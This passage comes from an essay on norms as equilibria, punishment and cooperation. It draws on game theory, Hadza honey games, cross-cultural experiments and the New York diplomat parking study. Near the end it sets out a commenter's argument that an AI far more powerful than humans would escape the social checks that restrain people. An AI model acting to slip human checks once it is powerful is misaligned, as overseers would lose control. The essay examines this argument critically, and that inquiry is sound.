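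Lesions explain little about why healthy people differ, and most people who steal have no brain lesion. A lesion also can't show where a rule comes from. Miller and colleagues counted drug abuse among their patients' crimes, along with theft and assault. If two patients had the same injury and then took the same drug, only one of them would be committing a crime if the drug were legal where the other lived.

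## Norms as equilibria, and how history selects them

Cooperation, like crime, can depend on how other people respond to what someone does. A group may cooperate even if no member cares about the others, as long as each does best by cooperating when the rest behave as expected. Such a pattern is a Nash equilibrium.

In a public goods game, four players start with 20 each and can contribute to a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally among them. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each ends with 32. If one player keeps her 20 while the other three contribute theirs, the pot grows from 60 to 96, everyone receives 24, and she ends with 44. As in the game with yen, a player always earns more by keeping her money, so four selfish players end with 20 each.

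Now suppose each player can spend 2 to take 6 from anyone who kept the money. If the other three all do this, the defector loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 she would have had by contributing, so contributing is now an equilibrium. As long as everyone contributes, nobody has to punish, and an observer would see four people who seem generous.

The arrangement is delicate because if one of the three doesn't punish, the defector ends with 32 and loses nothing by defecting. The old outcome is also still an equilibrium, because if nobody else contributes and nobody punishes, a contributor gets back only 8 of her 20. The two equilibria have the same players and rules, and differ only in what the players expect of one another.

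### Cooperation or anything else

Suppose there is no pot, but the group expects everyone to perform a rite that costs 5 and benefits nobody. Those who perform it end with 15. Anyone who skips it saves 5 but loses 18 if the others punish as before, and ends with 2. Everyone therefore performs the rite, although all four would be better off without it.

This is the result that Boyd and Richerson (1992) announced in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In these games, a behaviour is stable if

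its net cost to the person < the total fine for not doing it

Contributing has a net cost of 12, since each player gets back 8 of her own 20, and the rite costs 5. Both costs are below the three punishers' combined fine of 18, so punishment can sustain either norm. This condition doesn't include the benefit to other people. The rite is more stable than contributing, because one punisher's fine of 6 is enough to sustain it, while contributing needs all three.

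A group stuck with a bad norm can't easily change it from within. Noblit and Hadfield's *Normative Conflict and Normative Change* (2023) models a reformer who adopts a new norm and punishes those who keep to the old one. In the example above, she might stop performing the rite and pay into a pot instead. If all four switched, each would have 32 rather than 15. But if she switches alone, she loses 7 more by paying into the pot than she did by performing the rite, the others fine her 18, and she spends 6 punishing them, which leaves her 31 worse off in total.

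Noblit and Hadfield do find one way for a reformer to succeed. People will give in to her if conflict with her would hurt them more than conflict with everyone else. In the model, this requires that adopting the new behaviour itself make her such a formidable opponent. The two authors call these assumptions highly restrictive.

### Who punishes those who don't punish

Punishment also has to persist even though it lowers the punisher's payoff. When somebody defects in the first game, the three punishers end with 22 each, but a contributor who doesn't punish keeps 24. If people copy whoever does best, punishing should gradually disappear, and contributing with it. Byrnes's approval reward could give people a motive to punish, but people with that motive would still do slightly worse than contributors who don't punish.

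In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) reject three common explanations of punishment. The first is that a state does the punishing, but people cooperated before there were states. The second is that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but they always lose at least a little by harming someone. The third is that people also punish those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end, which Henrich and Boyd think "seems like a mathematical trick".

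Their own answer is that people copy the majority as well as the successful. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that people give to copying the majority. To keep contributing common without any punishment, *a* would have to be above 0.5, and at that level no new practice could ever spread, however useful. Punishing is much easier to keep common. Where nearly everyone contributes, punishers rarely have anything to do, so they earn almost as much as everyone else. If people fail to contribute by mistake with a small probability *e*, the weight needed is roughly

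*a* ≈ *e* × (cost of punishing ÷ loss to the person punished)

With mistakes 5% of the time and the costs used above, this is 0.05 × 2/6, or less than 0.02. If people conform even less than that, the same reasoning applies one level up, to punishing people who fail to punish. Those failures are rarer than failures to contribute, so punishing them costs even less. At some level the slightest tendency to conform is enough, and each level then supports the one below it.

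The argument explains how punishment lasts once it is common, but not how it becomes common. It also requires people to punish non-punishers, at least when the tendency to conform is very weak. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) doubt that people do this. Their simulations make more modest assumptions: punishers act only some of the time, defectors may start cooperating after being punished, and people belong to several overlapping groups. Punishing then benefits the punisher on balance, so it can evolve without conformity.

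Most such models also leave out people who punish contributors. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy and found that coordinated punishment could emerge but had limited stability. Groups could also coordinate on punishing cooperation, an example of the "anything else" in the 1992 title.

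### Punishment handed down

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied whether a tradition of punishing could form among students. Ten students sat around a table and played ten anonymous rounds in which each could contribute up to 50 cents to a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared out. Each player who chose to punish took 10 cents from everyone who had contributed too little. If nine players gave the full amount and one gave nothing, the defector gained 90 cents and the others 40. Four punishers reduced the defector's gain to 50 cents, the same as she would have gained if she had also contributed the full amount.

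After ten rounds the group wrote advice, which the experimenter read aloud to the next ten students. In a second experiment some players came back as "elders" instead. Baum and Richerson varied the price of punishing between series, and in the last three generations of each series the average number of punishers was as follows:

| Cost of punishing | Players punishing, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Free | 8.2 |
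| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

At 1 cent, punishing fell to a low level in all four series, then rose until about four students were punishing, almost exactly the number needed to make defection pointless. Different students punished in different rounds and generations, so no particular person was keeping the number at four. Baum and Richerson attribute this regularity to the group as a whole.

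The starting point had little lasting effect. One of the 1-cent series began with advice from a group in which nine of ten members had urged punishment, yet punishing fell to zero before recovering. The series settled at 4.25 punishers, close to the 5.0 in the series that began without advice. Tradition did delay one change. After several generations in which punishing cost 2 cents, the experimenters made it free. The next group, which included five elders who had neither punished nor recommended it, hardly punished, but the group after that did.

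The participants were students at one American university who could message one another in every round, and groups of newcomers already gave about 45 of their 50 cents. The study is therefore better evidence that enforcement can become a tradition than that cooperation depended on it. Participants who gave nothing when few others were punishing still earned slightly more than anyone else, which could weaken the tradition over a longer period.

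### How history decides

In the laboratory, the price of punishing mattered more than where a group started. In other situations the starting point decides everything. Suppose that people meet in pairs and each hunts either stag or hare. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a stag hunter whose partner goes after hare gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If a share *p* of the population hunts stag, stag brings in 4*p* on average, so it beats hare only if

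4*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.75

In a population where 80% hunt stag, hunting stag has an average payoff of 3.2 and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. If people copy whichever choice has the higher payoff, they will switch to stag until everyone hunts it. In a population where 70% hunt stag, its average payoff is only 2.8, so everyone ends up hunting hare. The two populations have the same kinds of people and the same payoffs, though a visitor might conclude that the stag hunters are more trusting by nature. A long-forgotten drought or quarrel could have caused the initial difference.

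In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modeled how conventions change over much longer periods. People in his model look at a sample of what others did recently and usually choose the best response, but occasionally make a mistake. If enough mistakes coincide, the whole population switches from one convention to another. In the long run, the population spends most of its time at the convention that is hardest to leave by accident.

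In the stag hunt, chance favours the hare convention, even though it leaves everyone poorer than stag would. In a band of 20 stag hunters, if six people hunt hare by mistake in the same season, only 70% are still hunting stag and hare becomes the better choice. To bring a band of 20 hare hunters back to stag, at least 16 would have to hunt stag by mistake in the same season. If each person independently makes a mistake one season in ten, six or more will do so together about once in 90 seasons, but the chance of 16 or more in a given season is about three in ten trillion.

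Young's result limits the influence of history without removing it. In a large population, enough simultaneous mistakes to change the norm could take longer to occur than the society lasts. Until they occur, to explain what the society does, we would have to know where it started.

### Marriage rules and trust in strangers

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), propose that an old marriage rule changed how people treat strangers. In the early Middle Ages, the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, began to forbid marriage between relatives, at its strictest even between sixth cousins. Clans that had kept property and alliances together by intermarrying broke up into small households. People then had to find spouses, partners and help among strangers, so norms of fairness towards strangers became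 more useful than loyalty to kin.

The researchers measured how many centuries each population had spent under the Western Church and how tightly its customs bound people to their extended families. Each additional 500 years under the Church was associated with a 91% lower rate of cousin marriage. Longer exposure was also associated with more trust in strangers and less conformity, both across countries and across regions within the same European country. Children of immigrants who grew up in Europe showed a similar pattern according to where their parents came from. Families therefore seem to pass on part of the difference, whatever institutions surround them.

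Kinship also predicted behavior outside surveys. Diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get parking tickets and less likely to pay them, according to *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019). Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, warned there against ranking societies on such results, since close families provide a financial safety net. Ranking societies by loyalty to relatives might well reverse the order.

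Joseph Henrich, another of the researchers, thinks the Church arrived at its rules largely by accident. He told reporters that none of the rules is in the Bible and that the Church "bumbled on to" the combination (Harvard Magazine, *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*). If he is right, Europeans came to trust strangers partly because of a policy that nobody adopted for that purpose.

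*Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits* counters that families in Western Europe were already small before the Church's programme, citing genetic and chemical analyses of ancient remains which suggest that early farmers there rarely married their cousins. The statistics also have a weakness, because neighbouring societies share climate, trade and ancestry as well as customs. *Neighbours and relatives* shows that many published correlations between cultures may reflect only these similarities. Comparing regions within a country reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Other researchers trace present-day levels of trust to different causes, and *The shadow of the family* mentions the self-governing cities of medieval Italy and the West African slave trade.

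The link between kinship and trust is thus better supported than the claim that the Church caused it. If the critics are right that the small family came first, trust in strangers would still depend on history, but on an earlier period.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly credits much of slavery's decline to the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, a belief that may itself have spread because it led believers to send missionaries abroad. History ran only once, so nobody can check whether people would have come to reject slavery without that belief.

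### Why norms are alike in so many places

Societies don't have the random assortment of mostly useless norms we might expect if punishment can sustain anything. One explanation is cultural group selection, in which groups with more useful norms grow, win wars or attract imitators, so their norms spread and displace others. In the games above, a group whose members end each season with 32 should outlast a group whose members spend 5 on a useless rite and end with 15.

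Genes can't easily spread in this way because migration and marriage between groups soon even out genetic differences. Norms can stay distinct even when people move, since newcomers learn the local rules or pay fines for breaking them. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people follow norms as blindly as they do in the theory's models. People often judge, design and reshape norms to suit themselves. Because a person's fortunes usually depend on the group's, the resulting norms often benefit the group too, especially when it has enemies.

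In response to this kind of view, Noblit and Hadfield argue that people often can't explain why their own customs are useful, and that deliberate attempts to improve institutions often fail. Both observations seem right, and they are compatible with Smith's view. For example, villagers can have good reasons to change their irrigation rules without knowing why their food taboos prevent illness.

The strongest evidence of convergence comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues. They searched ethnographers' records of 60 societies for moral judgements on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting others' property. In 961 of the 962 passages they found, people judged the behaviour to be good. The exception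 came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

So history seems to influence which kinds of behaviour count as good much less than how people practise them and towards whom. Nearly every society approves of bravery in defence of the group, but a brave raider may devastate a neighbouring group. Societies that respect property can still differ widely on who can own what, including whether one person can own another. Schulz and colleagues' findings about trust in strangers therefore don't conflict with Curry's.

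Curry's finding also doesn't show why the norms converge. Selection between groups would produce such agreement, but so would an inherited psychology, or people everywhere working out similar solutions to the same problems.

### Silly rules

Every society also has norms that look as pointless as the rite, such as rules about which harmless foods to avoid or which clothes to wear. Hadfield calls these "silly rules" and argues that they can be useful because they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. In earlier work, she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with others, explained that members of a group need to know whether the others still enforce its rules. Thefts and betrayals are rare, and finding out from a theft means someone has been robbed, but rules about dress come up every day. Someone who sees neighbours scold a man for wearing the wrong hat learns, without a theft,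 that these people probably punish thieves as well.

On this account, the rite might benefit the players after all. Suppose each player gives up 5 to perform it, but it reassures everyone that the others will punish, so all four contribute to the pot. Each then ends with 27, rather than the 20 they would have if they stopped trusting one another. This doesn't justify every useless custom, because a rite that took less from each player would send the same signal, and some customs hurt people far more than the information is worth.

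It does show that a rule's function is hard to tell from its content. Hadfield is therefore more interested in what people punish than in what they obey. In her view, people predict what others will punish, partly by watching an authority such as elders or a court, and join in because they expect trouble if they don't.

### Holding a value and behaving as if one did

Hadfield describes both norms and values as equilibrium outcomes of "dynamic behavioral systems". This is a plausible account of where they come from, but it leaves open whether an equilibrium implements a value or only makes people act as if they held one.

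In Maskin's sense, the rules of the punishment game don't implement cooperation, because self-interested players can also settle into an equilibrium where nobody contributes. Something else has to lead the players to the cooperative equilibrium, such as their history or an authority they all expect one another to follow.

The other senses of implementation depend on what would happen if circumstances changed. Suppose the experimenter multiplies contributions by 0.8 instead of 1.6, so that the pot loses money. If all four players still pay, each ends with 16, less than the 20 they started with. A player who refused would keep her 20 and receive 12 from the pot, but the others' fines would bring her down to 14, so she is better off paying. The pattern that looked like concern for the common good therefore continues even when it harms everyone. It doesn't implement the value of mutual benefit,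 although it produced the same behaviour for a time. It reliably produces conformity to whatever the others expect.

If the players meet after each round, notice the losses and agree to stop punishing people who keep their money, the group's behavior depends on whether the pot is useful. The players, the norm and the meeting would together implement mutual benefit, even if each player only wanted to be richer. Selection between groups also responds to benefits, but it may take generations, and it corrects a bad norm partly by ruining the people who follow it.

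Equilibria can also change what individuals care about. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated groups of 16 whose members inherited a tendency to value following norms for its own sake, with selection acting on both individuals and groups. When the norm encouraged punishment, cooperation rose above 80%, although the weight members gave to the norm evolved to only 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the norm favoured cooperation most strongly but encouraged punishment less, the tendency to follow it did not usually evolve, and in one such case only about 3% cooperated. In these simulations, modestly internalised norms supported high cooperation when combined with enforcement.

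Real groups probably contain a similar mixture. As with the two kinds of worker who walk round the vase, the difference would show once the fines stopped. Someone who valued mutual benefit would want to keep paying into the pot that multiplies money by 1.6, but would gladly stop paying into the one that multiplies it by 0.8.

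## Whether cooperativeness belongs to persons or to groups

If cooperation is an equilibrium that depends on what people expect of one another, then when someone leaves a generous group for a stingy one, their generosity should fall to the new group's level. If cooperation comes from a person's character or internalised values, their generosity should outlast the move, at least for a while. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, are among the few people who change groups often enough for researchers to compare the two possibilities.

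### Honey in Hadza camps

About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and 200 to 300 of them get most of their food by hunting and gathering. They live in camps of about 30 people that move every month or two, and anyone is free to leave for another camp. For *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (2018), Smith, Larroucau and colleagues visited 56 camps in four separate years between 2010 and 2016 and measured the cooperation of 383 people, 137 of them in two or more years.

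Each adult, in private with a researcher, received four straws of honey, a food the Hadza prize. Players could keep any number of straws and put the rest into a closed box. The researcher added three straws for every one in the box and, after everyone had played, shared the contents equally among the players. In a camp with ten players, a giver gets back only 0.4 of a straw for each straw given, but if all ten give everything, each leaves with 16 straws instead of four. On average, people gave 56% of their honey.

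Campmates tended to give similar amounts, while camps differed from one another. Small camps will differ by chance, so the researchers shuffled people among the camps 1,000 times on a computer. In all four years, the real camps differed more than the shuffled ones usually did. Yet on average, only 22% of a person's campmates were the same from one survey to the next.

Either generous people had sought one another out, or people had adjusted to whichever camp they were in. Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, a dissertation that reports the study at greater length, compares two predictors of what a person gave. Leaving out an adjustment for the year, the result was

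straws given now = constant + 0.50 × (campmates' average now) − 0.01 × (own straws last time)

If a woman's campmates give three straws on average in 2014, the formula predicts that she will give one straw more than if they give an average of one. Whether she gave four straws or none in 2013 makes almost no difference to the prediction. Adjusting for age, sex, marriage and similar factors lowers the coefficient for campmates' giving from 0.50 to 0.36, but what she gave in 2013 remains just as uninformative.

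The researchers found no sign that generous people sought one another out. Pairs who had given similar amounts were no more likely than other pairs to share a camp at the next survey, and generous people didn't keep more of their campmates than others did. When Smith asked Hadza whom they would like to live with, they cared more about how well a man hunted than about his character.

The comparison between the two predictors isn't quite fair, though, because a person's past giving is a single decision made one to three years earlier, while the campmates' average combines several people's decisions from the same few days. Hiraishi and colleagues' repeated games suggested that one round is a poor measure of a person. The Hadza data are consistent with a weak trait, in which each extra straw a person gave last time is associated with giving up to about a fifth of a straw more now.

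Campmates may also behave alike because they have had the same recent experiences. A camp that has eaten well for a week might be more generous than a hungry one, even if its members don't influence one another. In 2013, willingness to gamble honey also clustered by camp, which suggests that something other than norms about sharing contributed to the resemblance. Giving still clustered after the researchers controlled for willingness to gamble, but only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

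A second kind of evidence doesn't depend on the game. In 2016, Smith and assistants showed people photographs of their campmates and asked questions such as "Who shares the most food?" and "Who has the best heart?" If some people were reliably kinder than others, their campmates should have noticed. Smith measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), on which 0.3 counts as weak. The typical camp scored 0.19 each for good-heartedness, generosity and honesty, but 0.40 for who hunted best. Two people refused to rank anyone on honesty, saying that everyone in the camp was a liar. The Hadza did agree that generosity and hard work make a good heart, so they disagreed more about who was good-hearted than about what good-heartedness is.

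Strong sharing norms could produce this result by leaving few differences to notice. If everyone has to share meat, a generous man and a grudging one may hand over about the same amount. People might also judge their campmates by what they themselves received.

The honey game also doesn't show that people were following norms, since they might have given more where they expected others to repay them. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) reports that among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, reciprocal sharing was more common in camps whose membership changed less. If expected repayment explains the giving, cooperation would still depend on the group, because the stability of a camp's membership isn't a trait of any one member.

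### The cooperative phenotype

Studies of people in richer countries seem to contradict the Hadza results. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported on more than 1,400 people who had played several games anonymously online. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in the others, and choices made about four months apart were also correlated. The researchers called this lasting willingness to give something up to help others the "cooperative phenotype". It wasn't correlated with willingness to punish selfish players, so the people who contribute most aren't necessarily the ones who make others contribute.

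*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found similar stability among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* reports that people who each faced ten situations, including tests of trust, fairness and the division of labour, tended to behave consistently across them.

The designs differ in an obvious way. We can think of what a person gives as the sum of three parts:

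giving = the group's usual level + the person's usual difference from it + chance

Online players face much the same setting each time, so most of what persists in their behavior must come from differences between people. Hadza who change camps face a new group level of giving, which could hide such differences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because how far each person's giving was above or below the campmates' average didn't persist either.

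The difference may be partly due to timing, since four months is much shorter than three years. The online players were also playing with strangers and may have relied on habits from daily life. Smith cites laboratory experiments in which people who had spent time in a cooperative or selfish setting carried its habits into later games. Someone in Oslo who scores the same twice may therefore have a stable character, or their score may be stable because they still live in the same social environment. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* acknowledges that games can't show whether the stability is genetic or environmental.

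Longer experiments suggest how both findings could be right. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) analysed four experiments in China and Spain that ran for 28 or 35 days. Each day, researchers reshuffled about 150 participants into groups of six. The participants decided how much to take from a shared resource or how much to pay to avert a shared disaster. They also reported what they thought was right, what they believed others thought was right and what they expected others to do. Their own views of what was right tended to influence their choices most, followed by their beliefs about others and then their material interests.

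In the researchers' model, though, people's standards also change, moving towards what their groupmates do and towards what they have just done themselves. Suppose a man thinks it right to give 8 coins and joins a group whose members give 2. If his own standard has a weight of 0.6 and his expectation of the others has a weight of 0.4, he starts by giving

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

If his standard then closes 5% of the remaining gap to the group's level each week, it will have fallen to about 2.4 after a year, and he will give about 2.3. A researcher who tested him in his first week would find him much more generous than the rest of the group, but a year later he would look like a typical member. These numbers are invented, and the real experiments drew every group from one pool of participants, so nobody moved to a population with different norms.

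### How far societies differ

Differences between societies can be much larger than those between neighbouring camps. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose men hunt whales in large crews. Individuals' age, sex and wealth didn't explain the offers. How much people in a society traded in markets and how much they gained by working with others outside the family explained much more.

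Societies also differ in whom they punish. In 2008 the economists Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in 16 cities play a public goods game in which each player had 20 tokens and could fine the others. In some cities, players fined only those who contributed little. In others, they fined generous contributors just as much, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines or because they disliked being made to look bad. Average contributions were 18 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Players fined cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating.

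The differences in a recent study were much smaller. Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,371 people, most from around the Mediterranean, for *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*. Strangers from the same society played in pairs, and each decided how much to pay towards a common target. If the two payments added up to 16, both players received 15, and if they reached only 12, both received 10. Players in Japan invested 57% of their money and players in Türkiye 67%, with the other societies in between.

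The rules of this game probably help explain the narrow range. A player who expects the other to pay 8 gains 7 by also paying 8, and nothing by paying nothing. Contributing therefore doesn't require generosity as long as people trust each other to contribute. Expectations followed a similar pattern. Players in Japan expected their partners to invest 56%, and players in Türkiye expected 64%.

Jin and colleagues studied honour, or a person's worth in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. People cooperated more in societies whose members described them as valuing honour highly. Within a society, people who thought that others valued honour more also cooperated more. They also competed more in a separate game in which each player tried to take the other's money, so the same norms may support both cooperation and competition. People who themselves cared about defending their family's reputation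 cooperated more, while those who valued self-promotion and retaliation cooperated less.

### When children start to differ

Young children differ much less between societies than adults do. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied sharing in eight societies, including cities in Germany and India, rural communities in Ecuador and Vanuatu, and hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Each child could take both of two rewards, or take one and leave the other for a stranger. According to Neuroscience News' *New study on sharing shows social norms play a role*, children under seven mostly took both. Between 8 and 12, children in some societies shared increasingly often, coming to match the adults around them.

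The researchers also told some children that the generous choice was "right" and others that the selfish choice was. In all the societies, children became more responsive to such messages at about the age when their sharing began to differ between societies. What other members of a society judged to be correct predicted how much adults shared. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere become sensitive to norms in much the same way, and then learn different norms. This explanation fits the timing well, but children change in many other ways between 8 and 12, and any of these changes could contribute.

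Children can learn more than one set of sharing norms at once. In two villages in the Republic of the Congo, BaYaka foragers live beside Bandongo fisher-farmers. A BaYaka person with food to spare is expected to share it, whereas Bandongo families treat what they produce as their own and usually barter or sell it to other families. Exchange between the two peoples has further rules, such as which parts of an animal a BaYaka hunter receives when he hunts for a Bandongo employer. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) found that children learned the norms for sharing within and between the two peoples in middle childhood, rather than learning to share with their own people first, as the researchers had expected. Bandongo adults mostly said they had learned to share through instruction, while BaYaka adults mostly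 said they had learned by watching and imitating.

### Neighborhood X

In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) tested how quickly children in the Boston area can adjust to local norms. They asked 99 children aged 9 to 11 how people in their own neighbourhood behave. Each child then divided 13 quarters (25-cent coins) with an anonymous child from that neighbourhood. Next, the children watched a slideshow about a place called "Neighborhood X". Half of them saw people there clean off graffiti, return dropped money and wait their turn for the slide. The other half saw the same actors spray graffiti, pocket the money and push in.

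Afterwards, the two groups of children had very different beliefs about Neighborhood X, even about behaviour that the slides hadn't shown, such as recycling. They then divided another 13 quarters, this time with a child who supposedly lived in Neighborhood X. Children who had seen the pleasant version typically gave six, the same as at home, and those who had seen the unpleasant version typically gave five. The slides didn't show anyone sharing money this way, so the children weren't simply copying what they had seen. Their opinions about which behaviour was acceptable didn't change.

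Finally, the children could help the researchers by turning words into code, and could stop whenever they liked. The slideshow had no clear effect on how many words they coded. Children coded about 9% more words for each extra quarter they had given in their own neighbourhood. The experiment therefore found both that children gave less in a worse neighbourhood and that some children were more helpful than others across two quite different tasks. The differences between children might reflect their characters or the neighbourhoods they lived in, since those who described their neighbours as kinder also coded more words.

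The change in giving was small, and it may not have been conformity. The children may have given less because they thought a child from such a place deserved less or didn't belong to their group. Sadness doesn't explain the difference well. The unpleasant slides made children sadder, but their mood no longer clearly predicted their giving once the researchers took their beliefs about the neighbourhood into account. A better test would tell children they were playing in Neighborhood X with a visitor from their own neighbourhood. If they still gave less, they would be following the local norm, since they would have no reason to think badly of the recipient.

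The experiment also provides little evidence on whether good surroundings improve people. Most of the children were white, well-off and already giving about half, so there was little room for the pleasant version to make them more generous. Schroeder and colleagues cite other research in which children readily became less prosocial in selfish settings, but only teenagers and adults readily became more prosocial in generous ones.

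### A shared ability to learn norms

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed that humans have an evolved "norm psychology", a set of abilities and motives for working out local norms, adopting them and enforcing them. In experiments that Schroeder and colleagues describe, children gave more after watching two or three people give generously, but not after watching one person do it several times. This suggests that the children were looking for what people in general do, not simply imitating.

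This still doesn't show that the ability is specific to norms. A child who watches adults pocket dropped money could infer that the neighbours are selfish in the same way she infers that a dog bites. The motive to fit in could come from something like Byrnes's approval reward, which isn't specific to norms either. There is stronger evidence that people everywhere can pick up local norms than that evolution gave them a separate system for doing so.

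If this ability to learn develops similarly everywhere, it can't explain why students contribute three times as much in Boston as in Athens. The norms they learned and the institutions around them are more likely explanations. The ability still helps produce cooperation in both cities. It can also make people less cooperative, since someone who adapts readily to a generous camp may adapt just as readily to a selfish one.

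The parking tickets of diplomats in New York and the lasting differences among children of immigrants in Europe suggest that people do not adapt completely to the society around them. Hadza who change camps have less to adjust to, because the people they join already share their language, way of life and rules for dividing meat.

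## Inner values, outside enforcement and the balance of power

One way to tell an inner value from outside enforcement is to remove the enforcement and see what people still do. Norms and enforcement are hard to separate, because societies that disapprove of an offence usually punish it too. The two were separated by accident in New York, where until late 2002 officials from 149 countries drove on the same streets and none of them had to pay parking fines.

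### Parking without penalties

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied the parking tickets of United Nations diplomats. Police could ticket a car with diplomatic plates, but diplomatic immunity meant nobody could make the owner pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets worth over $18 million. About two in five were for stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance.

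In October 2002 the State Department let the city take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The yearly number of unpaid tickets per diplomat changed as follows:

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Chad | 125.9 | 0.00 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
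| Canada, Norway, Sweden | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly five unpaid tickets a week each, while Norway's had none in five years. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, based mostly on surveys of experts and investors. The fit is loose. Kuwait scores better than average on the index and was the worst offender, while Colombia scores worse than average and had no unpaid tickets. Even so, the researchers found a clear relationship after adjusting for the size of each mission. In their model, the expected number of tickets is proportional to

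*e*<sup>0.48 × corruption − 4.41 × enforcement</sup>

where enforcement is 0 before the change and 1 after it. Nigeria's corruption score is 3.36 points above Norway's. Moving from a country like Nigeria to one like Norway therefore multiplies the number of tickets by *e*<sup>−1.61</sup>, or about 0.2, a fall of 80%. Enforcement multiplies it by *e*<sup>−4.41</sup>, or about 0.012, a fall of more than 98%.

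The link with corruption remained after the researchers adjusted for national income, so it isn't just due to rich countries renting more parking spaces. It also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats were likely to be rushing to a meeting.

The differences between countries are evidence for internalised norms. If only the threat of punishment had kept people from parking illegally, all the diplomats would have done it once the threat was gone. The drop in violations after the 2002 crackdown is evidence for outside enforcement, because the diplomats' values didn't change that much in a month. The two results are compatible because the effects multiply. Suppose diplomats from one country average 50 tickets and those from another average 10. Enforcement cuts these to about 0.6 and 0.12, which removes nearly all the violations but still leaves the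 first group with five times as many as the second. Fisman and Miguel did find that the link between violations and corruption was about as strong after the crackdown as before it.

Inner restraint may also weaken when nothing supports it. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. In proportional terms, tickets rose fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level, and this rise happened almost entirely before the crackdown. The difference between countries was no longer statistically clear when each diplomat was compared only with his or her own earlier record.

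Diplomats in New York faced no legal punishment for parking illegally, but their foreign ministries could still have punished them, and newspapers at home could have embarrassed them. Fisman and Miguel found little sign of either. A search of 504 European news outlets produced only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the problem in general, and diplomats with many early tickets didn't leave their posts sooner. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence isn't conclusive. A Norwegian diplomat who parks legally because her colleagues in Oslo might hear about it is following a Norwegian norm, but she may not hold it as a value of her own.

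Immune diplomats did respond to other kinds of pressure. After the attacks of September 2001, their violations temporarily fell by about 80%, although the parking rules hadn't changed. *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel 2006), an earlier version of the study, speculates that diplomats feared police harassment or bad publicity. Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid also had about half as many unpaid tickets as those from otherwise similar countries. The researchers suggest goodwill as the reason, but fear of losing the aid could also explain the difference.

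### The argument from the balance of power

The crackdown worked because the city had found a way to inconvenience the diplomats. Some people think that most good behaviour depends on something like this. The online commenter who attributed human alignment to negotiation between people of similar power added that the brakes often come off once somebody gets a lot of it. Spelled out, the argument is:

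1. People behave well largely because others can resist or punish them.
2. Great power removes that check, and people who gain it often stop behaving well.
3. An agent much more powerful than any human would face even less of a check.
4. Therefore, what keeps humans aligned with one another would not restrain such an agent.

The commenter was thinking of AI more capable than people, and concluded that modelling it on the human brain wouldn't make it safe.

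The evidence from the diplomats supports the first premise only in part, because some missions were already parking legally without enforcement. It bears less on the second premise, because immunity from parking fines is a very small power. Experimenters have tested the second premise by giving people control over other people's money.

### Leaders and their followers' pay

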